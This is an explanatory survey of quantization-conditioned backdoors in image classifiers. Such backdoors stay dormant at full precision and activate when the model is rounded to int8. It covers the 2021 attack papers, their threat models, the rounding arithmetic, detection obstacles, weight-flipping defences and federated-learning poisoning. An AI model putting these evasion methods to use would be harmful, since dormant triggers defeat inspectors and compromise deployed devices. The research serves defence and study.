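# Backdoors in convolutional image classifiers that activate when the model is quantized

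## What is a quantization-conditioned backdoor in an image classifier?

A quantization-conditioned backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a neural network that stays inactive in the model its supplier releases and becomes active when someone quantizes that model, a routine conversion to lower numerical precision. In an image classifier, the active backdoor makes the network assign the attacker's chosen class to any image that carries a particular mark, usually a small white square. Li, Cai and colleagues coined the name in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024), a paper on defences, but the attack dates from 2021, when four research groups published versions of it within about eight months. "Compression" in this literature refers to compressing the model, whereas attacks such as *BppAttack* (2022) rely on quantizing the image.

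### Classifiers and ordinary backdoors

A convolutional classifier takes an image as a grid of pixel values and outputs a score for each class, choosing the class with the highest score. Most of its layers slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image or the previous layer's output, multiplying and adding at each position. Early filters respond to simple local patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of those patterns. The numbers in the filters are the network's weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. The values that each layer outputs for a given image are called activations.

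The attack papers use standard convolutional networks, including VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNet, and small public image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

An ordinary backdoor needs no quantization. In the best-known method, BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker stamps a trigger pattern onto some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class. A network trained on the mix of clean and poisoned images classifies normal images well but assigns images with the trigger to the target class. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) reports that poisoning 500 or fewer of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is enough, with a 6-by-6-pixel white square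 in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. A trigger can also be a physical object, such as a special pair of glasses that a face-recognition model associates with one person.

Researchers judge such a model by its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly, and its attack success rate, the share of triggered test images it places in the target class. When calculating attack success rate, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, excluded images that already belonged to the target class, while Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, counted every triggered test image. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 0% by the first method and 10% by the second.

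Because of this difference, two very different success rates can both mean that the trigger has little or no effect. Hong and colleagues report 11.3% for one of their ResNet18 models at full precision, which is close to what a clean network would give. Ma and colleagues report 0.63% for theirs. Their written definition doesn't mention excluding images of the target class, but they almost certainly excluded them, because a classifier that is right about 94% of the time would otherwise assign far more images to that class.

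### From floating-point weights to 8-bit integers

Training normally stores each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, and the network in that form is the full-precision model. Small devices have little memory and often cannot do floating-point arithmetic, so deployers convert the model to a smaller format. The usual choice is int8, the 256 whole numbers from −128 to 127. The result is the quantized model. Tian and colleagues give the conversion as

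Q(x) = round(x/s) + z

where x is the original number, s is the scale (the real-number size of one integer step) and z is the zero point, the integer that stands for zero.

With s = 0.01 and z = 0, dividing a weight of 0.0537 by s gives 5.37, which rounds to 5. Subtracting z from this integer and multiplying by s gives 0.05, so the conversion changes the weight by 0.0037. At this scale, no weight inside the representable range can change by more than 0.005, or half a step. Every weight between 0.045 and 0.055 also becomes 5, so an attacker has some freedom to change the full-precision model without changing the quantized one.

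The scale depends on the numbers being quantized. Tian and colleagues describe a simple rule that sets z to 0 and calculates the scale by dividing the difference between the largest and smallest weights by 2⁸, or 256. For weights ranging from −1.28 to 1.28, the scale is 0.01. Clipping sets any value that would fall outside the integer range to the nearest end of that range.

A deployer can choose one scale for a whole layer or a separate scale for each channel, meaning each filter in a convolutional layer. Suppose one filter in the layer described above has weights only between −0.128 and 0.128. With its own scale of 0.001, the weight 0.0537 becomes 54 and reads back as 0.054. The error is smaller than before and has the opposite sign, so the two options produce different quantized networks from the same released file. According to Hong and colleagues, PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most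 widely used deep-learning toolkits, support per-channel scales by default.

The software can compute the scales for the weights directly because the weights are fixed after training. Activations depend on the image, so their range isn't known until the network runs. The software can recompute the range for every image, which slows the model down, or the deployer can estimate it beforehand by calibration. The deployer runs the full-precision model on a small set of representative images, records the activations, and fixes values of s and z that keep the quantized activations close in distribution to the originals. Tian and colleagues used 1,000 training images for this. Ma and colleagues used 100, the default in the guide to TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones and other small devices. This form of calibration sets the activation ranges without retraining the weights.

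All of this describes post-training quantization, which converts a finished model. The alternative, quantization-aware training, simulates the rounding while the network is still learning. At each step the software converts weights and activations to integers and straight back to floating-point numbers, so the error that training is meant to reduce includes the damage from rounding. Training uses slopes to determine which way to move each weight, but rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The software therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces the rounding step with a simple function such as g(x) = x when it calculates slopes.

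Ma and colleagues note that quantization-aware training gives better accuracy but generally requires training the quantized model from scratch, while post-training quantization can come close with a little calibration data and far less effort. In these attacks, the victim uses post-training quantization. The attacks by Tian and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues adapt the simulated rounding from quantization-aware training to control how the model behaves after conversion.

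### What honest quantization costs

Converting a clean model to int8 barely reduces its accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained nine clean classifiers and converted each with TensorFlow Lite. Each cell shows clean accuracy before and after conversion. The MNIST dataset contains handwritten digits.

| Dataset | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.69% → 99.68% | 99.72% → 99.71% | 99.71% → 99.71% |
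| CIFAR-10 | 91.79% → 91.85% | 93.44% → 93.39% | 93.58% → 93.58% |
| GTSRB | 98.68% → 98.67% | 98.84% → 98.83% | 99.15% → 99.13% |

Quantizing the ResNet18 model on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, a net difference of five pictures in 10,000. The largest change in the table is a gain of 0.06 points. A deployer who sees changes this small has good reason to regard the quantized model as the same model in a smaller file.

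That confidence is justified at 8 bits but not at every bit width. In Hong and colleagues' clean baselines, a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 kept its 93.6% accuracy at 8 bits but dropped to 92.0% at 5 bits and to 84.7% at 4 bits, where only 16 integer values are available. MobileNetV2 dropped from 92.6% to 66.8% at 4 bits. The 8-bit attacks are more surprising because even an untampered model changes noticeably at the lower widths.

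### The four conditions

Tian and colleagues state the attacker's goal as one formula with four parts. Write f for the full-precision model and f̂ for the quantized one. Let x be a clean image whose true class is y, let x_tr be the same image with the trigger added, and let t be the target class. The attacker wants, for every image:

- f(x) = y: the full-precision model classifies the clean image correctly.
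- f̂(x) = y: the quantized model does too.
- f(x_tr) = y: the full-precision model also classifies the triggered image correctly.
- f̂(x_tr) = t: the quantized model puts the triggered image in the target class.

Good performance on clean images keeps the model useful and avoids suspicion. The backdoor is dormant at full precision because the model still classifies triggered images correctly, so a tester who had the exact trigger and stamped it on a thousand pictures would see normal results. Only the last condition gives the attacker a way to exploit the model. Li and colleagues later wrote a general training objective for these attacks, with one term for each of the four conditions.

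No trained network satisfies the formula for every image, so in practice the conditions become percentages. Ma and colleagues' compromised ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 came close to the ideal:

| | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 93.93% | 0.63% |
| Quantized model | 93.47% | 99.71% |

The compromised model was slightly more accurate than the clean one both before and after quantization. Its accuracy fell by 0.46 points when quantized, compared with 0.05 for the clean model, but a deployer would have no clean model to compare it with and would be unlikely to notice such a small loss.

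An ordinary backdoor, by contrast, works both before and after quantization. Hong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a standard backdoor and measured a success rate of 98.3% at full precision and 97.5% at 8 bits. The success rate of their quantization-conditioned version rose from 11.3% at full precision to 99.2% at 8 bits. A later paper, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026), replicated the attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Its ordinary backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time at full precision, and both kinds exceeded 90% at 8 bits.

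The definition also excludes a related attack with a similar name, described in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), in which the attacker interferes with the quantization procedure by feeding it a second calibration set of backdoored images. With a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the attacker finishes tampering before the model leaves its supplier, and the deployer's tools are genuine and work as intended.

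### The four papers of 2021

Tian and colleagues, at Nanjing University and the University of Virginia, released their preprint in April 2021 and later published it in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*. They attacked PyTorch's 8-bit quantization and also pruning, which compresses a model by deleting weights or filters of little importance. Li and colleagues credit them with the first demonstration.

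Ma and colleagues put their preprint and code online in August 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* published the paper online in May 2023. Their attack worked against TensorFlow Lite as well as PyTorch Mobile. They found the single combined objective used by Tian and colleagues unstable, so they used a two-stage procedure instead.

Hong and colleagues at Oregon State University and the University of Maryland followed in October 2021 with a broader paper, which they presented at NeurIPS. Besides backdoored models, they trained some that misclassified one chosen picture after quantization and others that became no better than guessing. One ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.2% to 10.0% when it was quantized to 8 bits. These additional attacks need no trigger, so they are not backdoors, but they exploit the same difference in behavior between the full-precision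 and quantized models.

Ma and colleagues also compare their results with a fourth attack, QUASI (for "quantization-specific"), which Pan, Zhang and colleagues published in *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference in December 2021. As in the other attacks, the trigger has no effect at full precision, and ordinary quantization completes the backdoor. Pan and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% after quantization. Ma and colleagues cite 82.0% for the weakest reported case, which is VGG13, a smaller relative of VGG16, trained on a set of small skin lesion images called DermaMNIST. They add that Pan and colleagues' paper reports no variance across repeated runs and no test against a commercial toolkit.

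Unlike the other three papers, the fourth focuses on models that users receive already quantized. Pan and colleagues argue that quantizing a network well takes expertise, so many users will download a low-precision model from a third party, and that almost no method existed for checking one. If a victim suspects the provider and examines the original full-precision model, the backdoor will be dormant and the trigger will do nothing, which makes the attack hard to trace to its source. Tian and colleagues instead describe dormancy as a way to get the model past an inspection before anyone quantizes it.

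All four groups assumed that the attacker took part in training the model. In a later variant, *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh et al., 2024), the attacker plants the backdoor through poisoned training images alone. The attacker develops the trigger on a substitute model, so they need no knowledge of the victim's network.

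## What deployment setting did the attacks assume?

The attacks need one party to train a classifier at full precision and a separate party to quantize it and run it on a device. The researchers also assumed that anyone who checked the model for backdoors would do so after training but before quantization, which is the least certain part of the scenario.

### From the server to the device

Ma and colleagues give two reasons to run a classifier on the user's device instead of sending images to a company's server. Using a server requires a network connection for every prediction, and the delay is a serious problem for real-time uses such as autonomous driving. It also requires users to hand over personal data. However, the device's hardware may be very limited. Many devices use microcontrollers, which are complete small computers on a single chip, and Ma and colleagues cite an estimate of more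 than 250 billion of them worldwide in 2020. A full-precision model can take up a few hundred megabytes, while most such devices have only a few megabytes of memory.

Int8 suits chips that lack floating-point arithmetic, and it cuts the weights to a quarter of their size. Tian and colleagues also cite a speedup of two to three times on phone processors.

Even at a quarter of its original size, a quantized model may be too large for a microcontroller. Well-known image networks have tens of millions of weights, and ten million weights take up 40 megabytes at full precision and 10 megabytes at int8. The VGG16 and ResNet models in the experiments suit a phone better than a chip with a few megabytes of memory. MobileNet, which Tian and colleagues and Hong and colleagues also attacked, is much smaller. Ma and colleagues, who emphasize microcontrollers the most, describe tests on a computer with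 an x86 processor, the kind found in most PCs, but none on a microcontroller.

### What the conversion tools offered

TensorFlow Lite includes a converter, which turns a trained model into a compact .tflite file, and software that runs the file on the device. In 2021 it supported Android, iOS and Linux. Ma and colleagues chose it as their main target because they considered it the only product-ready tool of its kind, and cite a figure of more than 4 billion mobile devices using it by 2020.

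The converter offered three main kinds of post-training quantization, which TensorFlow's guide compared as follows in July 2024. The Edge TPU is a Google accelerator chip that works only with integers.

| Option | Size | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic range | 4 times smaller | 2 to 3 times faster | CPU |
| Full integer | 4 times smaller | More than 3 times faster | CPU, Edge TPU, microcontrollers |
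| Float16 | 2 times smaller | Faster on a GPU | CPU, GPU |

Dynamic-range quantization recomputes the activation ranges while the model runs, and full-integer quantization sets them beforehand by calibration. Float16 quantization keeps the numbers in floating point but shortens them from 32 bits to 16.

Ma and colleagues assumed that the deployer would choose full-integer quantization with int8 weights. Edge TPUs required this, and it was the natural choice for microcontrollers, but TensorFlow's guide recommended starting with dynamic range quantization because it needs no calibration images. Both options round the weights to 8 bits, and the backdoor depends on that rounding. Float16 quantization leaves far smaller rounding errors.

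PyTorch Mobile was still a beta release, though PyTorch described it as already "in wide scale production use". It supported int8 through two sets of low-level routines, FBGEMM for x86 processors and QNNPACK for the ARM processors in mobile devices. Tian and colleagues focused on ARM, where computing power is scarcer and compression matters more.

### Supplier, tester and deployer

The attacks assume that the model's supplier has full control over training. In one scenario, a customer without the computing power or expertise to train a network sends the training data to a malicious company that offers this service. In the other, the attacker posts a finished model on a public site such as GitHub and waits for someone to download it.

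The model's supplier knows the architecture, the training data and, most usefully, the conversion tool. TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch are public, so the supplier can quantize the model exactly as a deployer would and measure how well the backdoor works before releasing the model. The supplier does not need access to the deployer's computer.

The attacker supplies the model but does not control its quantization. Tian and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the tool, the processor type and the 8-bit format, but not which images the deployer would use for calibration. They considered a deployer who samples the original training set and one who uses other images, perhaps because the training data is private.

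The three main papers divide the remaining work differently:

| | Tian and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model reaches the victim | Public model repository | Outsourced training or public download | Download of a pre-trained model |
| Who tests the full-precision model | The repository or an independent service | The user, if anyone | No separate tester |
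| Conversion | PyTorch, 8 bits | TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, 8 bits | Several bit widths from 8 down to 4 |
| What the attacker knows | Training data and tool, but not the calibration images | Architecture, training data and tool | Training data, model and loss function |

Tian and colleagues give the tester the largest role. Their tester runs the best available backdoor detectors on the submitted model but doesn't know that anyone will compress it later. They also assume that the attacker can't directly fool those detectors and so has a reason to keep the backdoor dormant. The deployer then downloads the approved model, compresses it and measures its accuracy, but runs no security tests, either because they trust the repository or because they don't know how.

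Hong and colleagues assume that the user downloads one model and quantizes it for whatever hardware is available, so the attacker prepares for several bit widths at once.

A compromised model on a device does nothing malicious until someone shows it the trigger. Tian and colleagues do not test this step, but they suggest that an attacker could track which developers obtain the model, scan app stores for products that use it, or persuade a particular developer to adopt it. Ma and colleagues add that many small devices work unattended, which makes it easier to place a trigger in front of the camera. All three groups ran their experiments on models they had compromised themselves, and none of the papers documents a quantization-conditioned backdoor in a product.

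### Would the inspection come before quantization?

A dormant backdoor is harder to build than an ordinary one, and ordinary backdoors also survive conversion to int8. The extra work is mainly useful if someone tests the full-precision model and nobody tests the quantized one. (Pan and colleagues describe a separate benefit, related to tracing the culprit.) Tian and colleagues acknowledge that testing full-precision models for backdoors was "not commonplace" among model repositories when they wrote. They expected it to become commonplace because more models were being published, developers were becoming more aware of the risks, and research on detection was expanding.

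Ma and colleagues assume that the same person tests and deploys the model. They describe a user with little computing power, expertise or programming skill, who may still run research-grade backdoor detectors on a downloaded model. Tian and colleagues' setting is more plausible, since a repository could employ specialists to test models while its users remained amateurs.

Ma and colleagues give three reasons why a user who did inspect the model would choose the full-precision version.

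Researchers built the detectors for floating-point models. One detector, MNTD, learns to recognise backdoored networks from their raw output scores, but in an int8 model each score can take only 256 values. Another, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that pushes every image into the same class. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and TensorFlow Lite provides no way to calculate them from a .tflite file. An inspector would have to extract the integer weights and scales, match them to the network's architecture, and build a floating-point model that reproduces the quantized arithmetic.

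This is inconvenient, but the two papers' experiments show that people can get around it. Ma and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on quantized models and found the backdoor in some of them, and Tian and colleagues had good results with MNTD on models quantized in PyTorch. The deployer still has the original network. Since both attacks work by exploiting how the weights are rounded, a tester could round the weights, convert them back to floating point and put them into that network. The result would probably contain the active backdoor in a form that Neural Cleanse can examine.

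The second reason is that running a quantized model on an ordinary computer can be slow, and speeding it up takes skill. On Ma and colleagues' x86 computer, an int8 TensorFlow Lite model took about 6 seconds to classify one image. At that rate, checking 1,000 images takes an hour and 40 minutes, and one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 83 hours. To train their attack, the researchers wrote an emulator that stores each integer as a floating-point number (5 becomes 5.0) so that the computer can use its fast floating-point arithmetic. This cut a training pass to roughly 2 minutes. A novice is unlikely to be able to write such an emulator, because it has to copy the details of a particular conversion, such as whether each layer or each channel has its own scale.

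A security service could write the emulator, however, and would have to do so only once for each conversion method. Ma and colleagues also note that the slowness occurs on x86 machines, not on microcontrollers that support integer arithmetic. A deployer can therefore run simple tests on the target device, although those tests would need some way of guessing the trigger.

The third reason is that if users convert one model into N formats, someone has to carry out N inspections instead of one. This objection is strong for a repository, whose operators can't know which format each visitor will choose, but weak for a deployer who ships a single int8 version and has only one file to inspect. According to Ma and colleagues, TensorFlow Lite quantizes the weights in the same way for full-integer quantization, dynamic-range quantization and a variant with 16-bit activations, so one examination of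 the rounded weights would cover much of what matters in all three.

The three reasons are best read as a prediction about users who have never heard of this attack. Ma and colleagues don't offer them as advice, and after their detection experiments they recommend examining the quantized model carefully. Tian and colleagues recommend the same and compare the problem to "time-of-check, time-of-use", a well-known type of software flaw in which an attacker changes a file after a program checks it but before the program opens it. In the quantization attack, the deployer makes the change by quantizing the model with a legitimate tool.

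The prediction about deployers has some support in the guides they follow. Hong and colleagues observed in 2021 that the PyTorch and TensorFlow guides often didn't recommend checking a quantized model for malicious behaviour. Google's tutorial on integer quantization ends by comparing the converted and original models' accuracy, a check that the compromised models pass.

### The report to Google

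Ma and colleagues reported their attack to the TensorFlow Lite team at Google. By their account, the team confirmed that no change to the TensorFlow Lite implementation could prevent the attack, because the weakness lies in the general design of post-training quantization. Ma and colleagues also informed Facebook's PyTorch team but do not describe a response.

Google's reply makes sense, because the attack relies on the converter's ordinary rounding and there is no bug to fix. Deployers therefore can't expect a routine software update to solve the problem, but they can defend against the attack by altering the weights before conversion or testing the model afterwards.

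### A route without a malicious supplier

Hong and colleagues also tested a federated learning case in which the organisation that produces the model is honest. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it on local data, and the server combines the changes they send back. Privacy protections can hide each participant's changes from the server, which makes malicious changes hard to spot.

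The simulation had 100 participants training AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Each held 500 training images that no other participant had. The attacker controlled five participants and didn't know what the others were sending or how the server combined the changes. The server picked ten participants at random in each round, so about 42% of rounds would include at least one that the attacker controlled.

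The five behaved normally for roughly 2,000 rounds, while the model reached a stable accuracy. They then began sending changes calculated with the attack's loss function. Over the next 350 rounds, the attack's success rate on the 4-bit model rose from 20% to 81%. At full precision, the success rate remained below 20% and accuracy was above 78%.

The experiment shows that an attacker can plant this kind of backdoor by controlling only a small share of the participants in training. It is less clear how useful the backdoor would be, because the result is for 4 bits, where quantization damages even a model that has not been attacked. In a companion experiment with the same set-up, where the attacker aimed to ruin accuracy, the 4-bit model had only 44% accuracy before the attack began. Few deployers would release a classifier that had lost so much accuracy when quantized. A success rate of 81%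 at 8 bits would be much more worrying, but Hong and colleagues report only the 4-bit figure for this experiment.

### The tools in 2026

Both of the 2021 tools have successors. Google renamed TensorFlow Lite "LiteRT" in September 2024 to reflect its support for models from other toolkits, such as PyTorch and JAX, according to 9to5Google's *Google renames TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT, TensorFlow brand remains* (2024). Existing TensorFlow Lite packages still work, but Google now adds new features and performance improvements only to LiteRT. TensorFlow's maintainers also plan to remove the old module from future versions, as *TensorFlow 2.20 Sets the Stage for TensorFlow Lite's Deprecation* reports. That module contains the converter that Ma and colleagues attacked.

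Much of the path from supplier to device has stayed the same. Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) confirm in *LiteRT* that the new software keeps the .tflite format and still runs existing models. Developers can now also convert a PyTorch model to .tflite in one step, so a model from either of the main toolkits can reach a device this way. The biggest change is in hardware. Google's recent work on LiteRT concentrates on graphics processors and NPUs, which are chips designed to run neural networks, and much of that work is for language models.

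Post-training conversion to int8 is still a normal way to prepare models for small devices. In July 2026, Google's *Post-training quantization* still included instructions for it and described integer-only models as "a common use case" for microcontrollers and Edge TPUs. On phones with capable graphics processors, developers have other options, including float16, so a classifier on a phone may not be converted to int8.

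PyTorch Mobile is no longer actively supported, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torch.utils.mobile_optimizer*, which directs developers to ExecuTorch, a tool Meta introduced in 2023. PyTorch's *ExecuTorch* page lists phones, wearables, embedded devices and microcontrollers among the tool's targets. Meta uses ExecuTorch in its own products. PyTorch names computer vision on small devices as one of ExecuTorch's applications and mentions tools for quantizing models.

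The 2021 experiments predate LiteRT and ExecuTorch, the successors to TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. The TensorFlow Lite results are more likely to carry over, because LiteRT began as TensorFlow Lite under a new name and still reads the same files. ExecuTorch is a new library, so an attacker would have to check how its conversion tools round the weights before relying on a model prepared for PyTorch Mobile.

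## How can rounding switch on a backdoor when it leaves accuracy almost unchanged?

Rounding discards information, so a huge number of full-precision models turn into the same quantized model. An attacker who supplies the model can choose to release one that is unaffected by the trigger, even though the trigger activates the backdoor in its quantized version. Accuracy barely changes because the attacker trains both versions to classify ordinary images correctly, and a normal accuracy test contains no triggers.

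### Many full-precision models share one quantized model

*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) describes quantization as a function that maps every possible set of weights to one of a smaller number of sets. In the earlier example, every weight between 0.045 and 0.055 becomes 5, and the 32-bit format can represent about 2.7 million different numbers in that interval. A ResNet18 has roughly 11 million weights, each with its own interval.

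A weight in the middle of its interval can move half a step in either direction without changing its integer, while one near the edge can move almost a full step one way and hardly at all the other. The supplier also has to keep the scale the same. If the largest weight in a layer sets the scale, changing that weight moves the boundaries of every interval. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the scales and limit each weight to half a step of movement when they retrain the full-precision model.

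Models with the same integers and scales behave almost identically once quantized. The only remaining difference is in the activation ranges set by calibration.

Two models with the same integers have very similar weights at full precision, so after ordinary training they behave alike. The attack works because many tiny differences between the weights can add up to a difference in behavior.

### How small errors add up

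This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one neuron receives every pixel of a 6-by-6 white square, the trigger that Ma and colleagues used. Each pixel has three colour values, so the square covers 108 inputs, all equal to 1 because the square is white. With a scale of 0.01, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005.

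Rounding changes the neuron's total by the sum of each weight's error multiplied by its input:

Δ = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + e₁₀₈x₁₀₈

If all 108 rounding errors are +0.005, the total rises by 108 × 0.005 = 0.54. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −0.005 and +0.005, they mostly cancel. Each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12, or about 0.0029, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.0029 × √108, or about 0.03. Aligned errors therefore move the total about 18 times as far as typical random ones. Ordinary training does nothing to align the errors, and the chance that 108 random errors all have the same sign is about 1 in 10³².

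A shift of 0.54 matters only if it moves the neuron's total across a threshold. In many networks that threshold is zero, because a neuron with a negative total outputs zero. If the neuron's total on a triggered image is −0.3 at full precision, it outputs zero and later layers receive no sign of the trigger. Aligned rounding errors raise the total to 0.24, so the neuron produces a positive output that later layers can use to favour the target class. Random errors would leave the total near −0.3.

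If the total on an ordinary image is −2, even a shift of 0.54 leaves the neuron off, so the classification stays the same. Rounding can therefore change the result for nearly every triggered image but almost no clean ones.

Real networks are more complicated than this neuron. The filters in VGG16 are only 3 by 3 pixels, so a first-layer filter receives 27 values from the image at a time and never covers the whole trigger. The effect has to build up over several layers. Later filters combine up to 4,608 inputs, so small errors can add up to more. If those inputs are equal, rounding errors that all push the total in the same direction could move it about 118 times as far as random errors typically would. Each filter also slides across the whole image, so its rounding errors affect its response to other bright areas as well as to the trigger.

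The example also ignores the rounding of activations and sets every error to its maximum. In the actual attacks, training finds a useful pattern of errors across millions of weights, and many of those errors can be small or point the other way. Ma and colleagues relied only on errors in the weights and did not need to exploit the biases, the constants that a network adds to its neurons' totals.

Such a pattern doesn't have to make the weights look unusual. Hong and colleagues compared clean and backdoored ResNet models trained on CIFAR-10 and found that their weights had the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and values from −0.63 to 1.19. The backdoor depends on how the weights' rounding errors combine, and a distribution shows only how many weights have each value.

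### Random changes and general fragility

Hong and colleagues used two sets of 40 AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10 to test whether any small disturbance to the weights could make quantization dangerous. If so, the attack would not need careful alignment.

In one set of experiments, the researchers added random noise to the weights, matching its size to the changes made by their own accuracy-destroying attack. Quantization then reduced accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. A clean AlexNet already loses about that much at 4 bits, falling from 83.2% to 72.9%, so the noise did little to make quantization more harmful.

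The other 40 networks had ordinary backdoors, with a 4-by-4 white square as the trigger. Quantization changed their attack success rate by an average of 9.6 points. With the quantization-conditioned backdoor, the success rate on AlexNet rose 86 points, from 9.6% at full precision to 95.9% at 8 bits.

Larger gaps can occur by accident at low precision, but they may not help an attacker. In the same paper, 4-bit quantization broke one ordinary AlexNet backdoor, which worked 98.5% of the time at full precision and 98.7% at 8 bits, but only 12.2% at 4 bits.

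Hong and colleagues also tried to make a network fragile in general, without targeting a specific failure. One training objective increased the trace of the Hessian, which measures how sharply the network's training loss curves as its weights change. Another used label smoothing, which makes the network less confident in its answers, so a smaller disturbance might change them. The table compares the accuracy of these AlexNets with that of a clean AlexNet and one compromised by the group's accuracy-destroying attack. None of these models has a backdoor.

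| Training objective | Full precision | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| Larger Hessian trace | 82.6% | 82.4% | 79.9% | 65.9% | 26.1% |
| Label smoothing | 84.4% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy-destroying attack | 81.2% | 22.3% | 30.5% | 32.6% | 32.7% |

At 8 bits, the network with the larger Hessian trace lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, while the network under the targeted attack lost almost 59. At 4 bits, the network with the larger Hessian trace did even worse than the attacked one. General fragility is enough to cause a large loss of accuracy when the rounding errors are large, but at 8 bits the attacker has to prepare the network for the particular errors that rounding will cause.

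The backdoor worked in AlexNets that were no more sensitive to weight changes overall than clean ones. The average Hessian trace, a measure of this sensitivity, was 1,123 for the backdoored models and 1,096 for the clean ones, a difference well within the variation between models. In other architectures, the backdoored models' average trace was higher for ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but lower by half for VGG16.

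### What happens when the rounding changes

Li and colleagues traced how these backdoors activate to nearest rounding, the usual method of rounding each weight to the closest integer. In their account, the attacker chooses full-precision weights whose rounding errors activate the backdoor. They also proposed that the weights with the largest errors matter most, because a larger error leaves more room to encode the hidden behaviour.

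To test this, Li and colleagues trained three ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with the attack by Ma and colleagues. They then reversed the rounding of some weights, rounding down those that would normally go up and vice versa. In some trials they started with the weights that had the largest rounding errors, and in others with those that had the smallest. They describe this as flipping "neurons", although their equations round each weight separately.

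Flipping the 10% with the largest errors reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero at both 8 and 4 bits. Flipping those with the smallest errors was less effective. At 8 bits, clean accuracy fell much less than the attack success rate, but at 4 bits the results varied widely and accuracy sometimes dropped sharply.

Flipping the weights with the largest rounding errors reverses the direction of those errors without making them much bigger, which helps explain why clean accuracy can survive. A weight equal to 5.49 steps normally rounds to 5, with an error of 0.49 steps. Flipping it to 6 gives an error of 0.51 steps in the opposite direction. Flipping a weight equal to 5.05 steps would instead increase its error from 0.05 to 0.95 steps.

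The backdoor was more delicate than the one-neuron example suggests. In that example, flipping about a tenth of the 108 weights would reduce the shift from 0.54 to about 0.43, which is still enough to switch the neuron on. The real backdoors may have had a smaller margin, or the effects of flipping may have multiplied from layer to layer.

The evidence that rounding activates the backdoor is stronger than the evidence that the size of the rounding errors matters. Li and colleagues built a defence that learns which weights to round the other way, giving priority to those with large errors. When they removed that priority at 8 bits, the attack success rate after the defence was 2.99% instead of 2.38%. The difference could easily be chance, since their results often varied by more than that between runs. This version also tried to preserve each layer's normal output, so it doesn't isolate the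 effect of error size as well as the flipping experiment does.

Some weights affect both the backdoor and clean accuracy. Li and colleagues removed the neurons with the top 10% of errors one at a time and found that most had a strong effect on the backdoor, while some were also important for clean accuracy. This may be why flipping reduces clean accuracy so much at 4 bits. When they optimised only for flipping, without protecting the network's normal output, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 51.5% at 4 bits but only from 85.2% to 83.2% at 8 bits.

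Another of their experiments limits the claim about nearest rounding. They trained a ResNet18 with a backdoor meant to activate under both nearest rounding and complete flipping, which rounds every weight to the other neighbouring integer. At 8 bits, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with nearest rounding and 98.6% with complete flipping, compared with 0.8% at full precision. Clean accuracy stayed above 92% throughout.

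So a backdoor can also work with a rule other than nearest rounding, if the attacker prepares for that rule. A single neuron could not behave this way, because flipping the rounding of every weight would reverse its shift. In a network, however, some neurons could respond to an upward shift and others to a downward one. Training for several rounding rules still doesn't cover every possible choice, and the defence, which flipped the rounding of only some weights, reduced this model's attack success rate to 1.7%.

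Later work also supports the importance of rounding. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* presents an attack that tampers with quantization instead of training. It shows that the choice of how to round can create a backdoor even if nobody has prepared the full-precision weights for one. It also notes that small changes to the quantization process can weaken or disable the earlier attacks. The paper doesn't settle whether the largest rounding errors matter most, and the direct evidence for that still comes from three models with the same architecture, dataset and attack.

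### Why 8 bits was the harder case

Using fewer bits makes each integer step larger and gives the attacker more room. For a common scheme centred on zero, *Quantization Blindspots* gives the scale as

s = max|θ| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

where max|θ| is the size of the largest weight and b is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01 at 8 bits and about 0.18 at 4 bits. The table applies these scales to the neuron with 108 trigger inputs.

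| Bits | Scale | Largest shift with aligned errors | Typical shift with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 2.21 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 4.57 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 9.80 | 0.54 |

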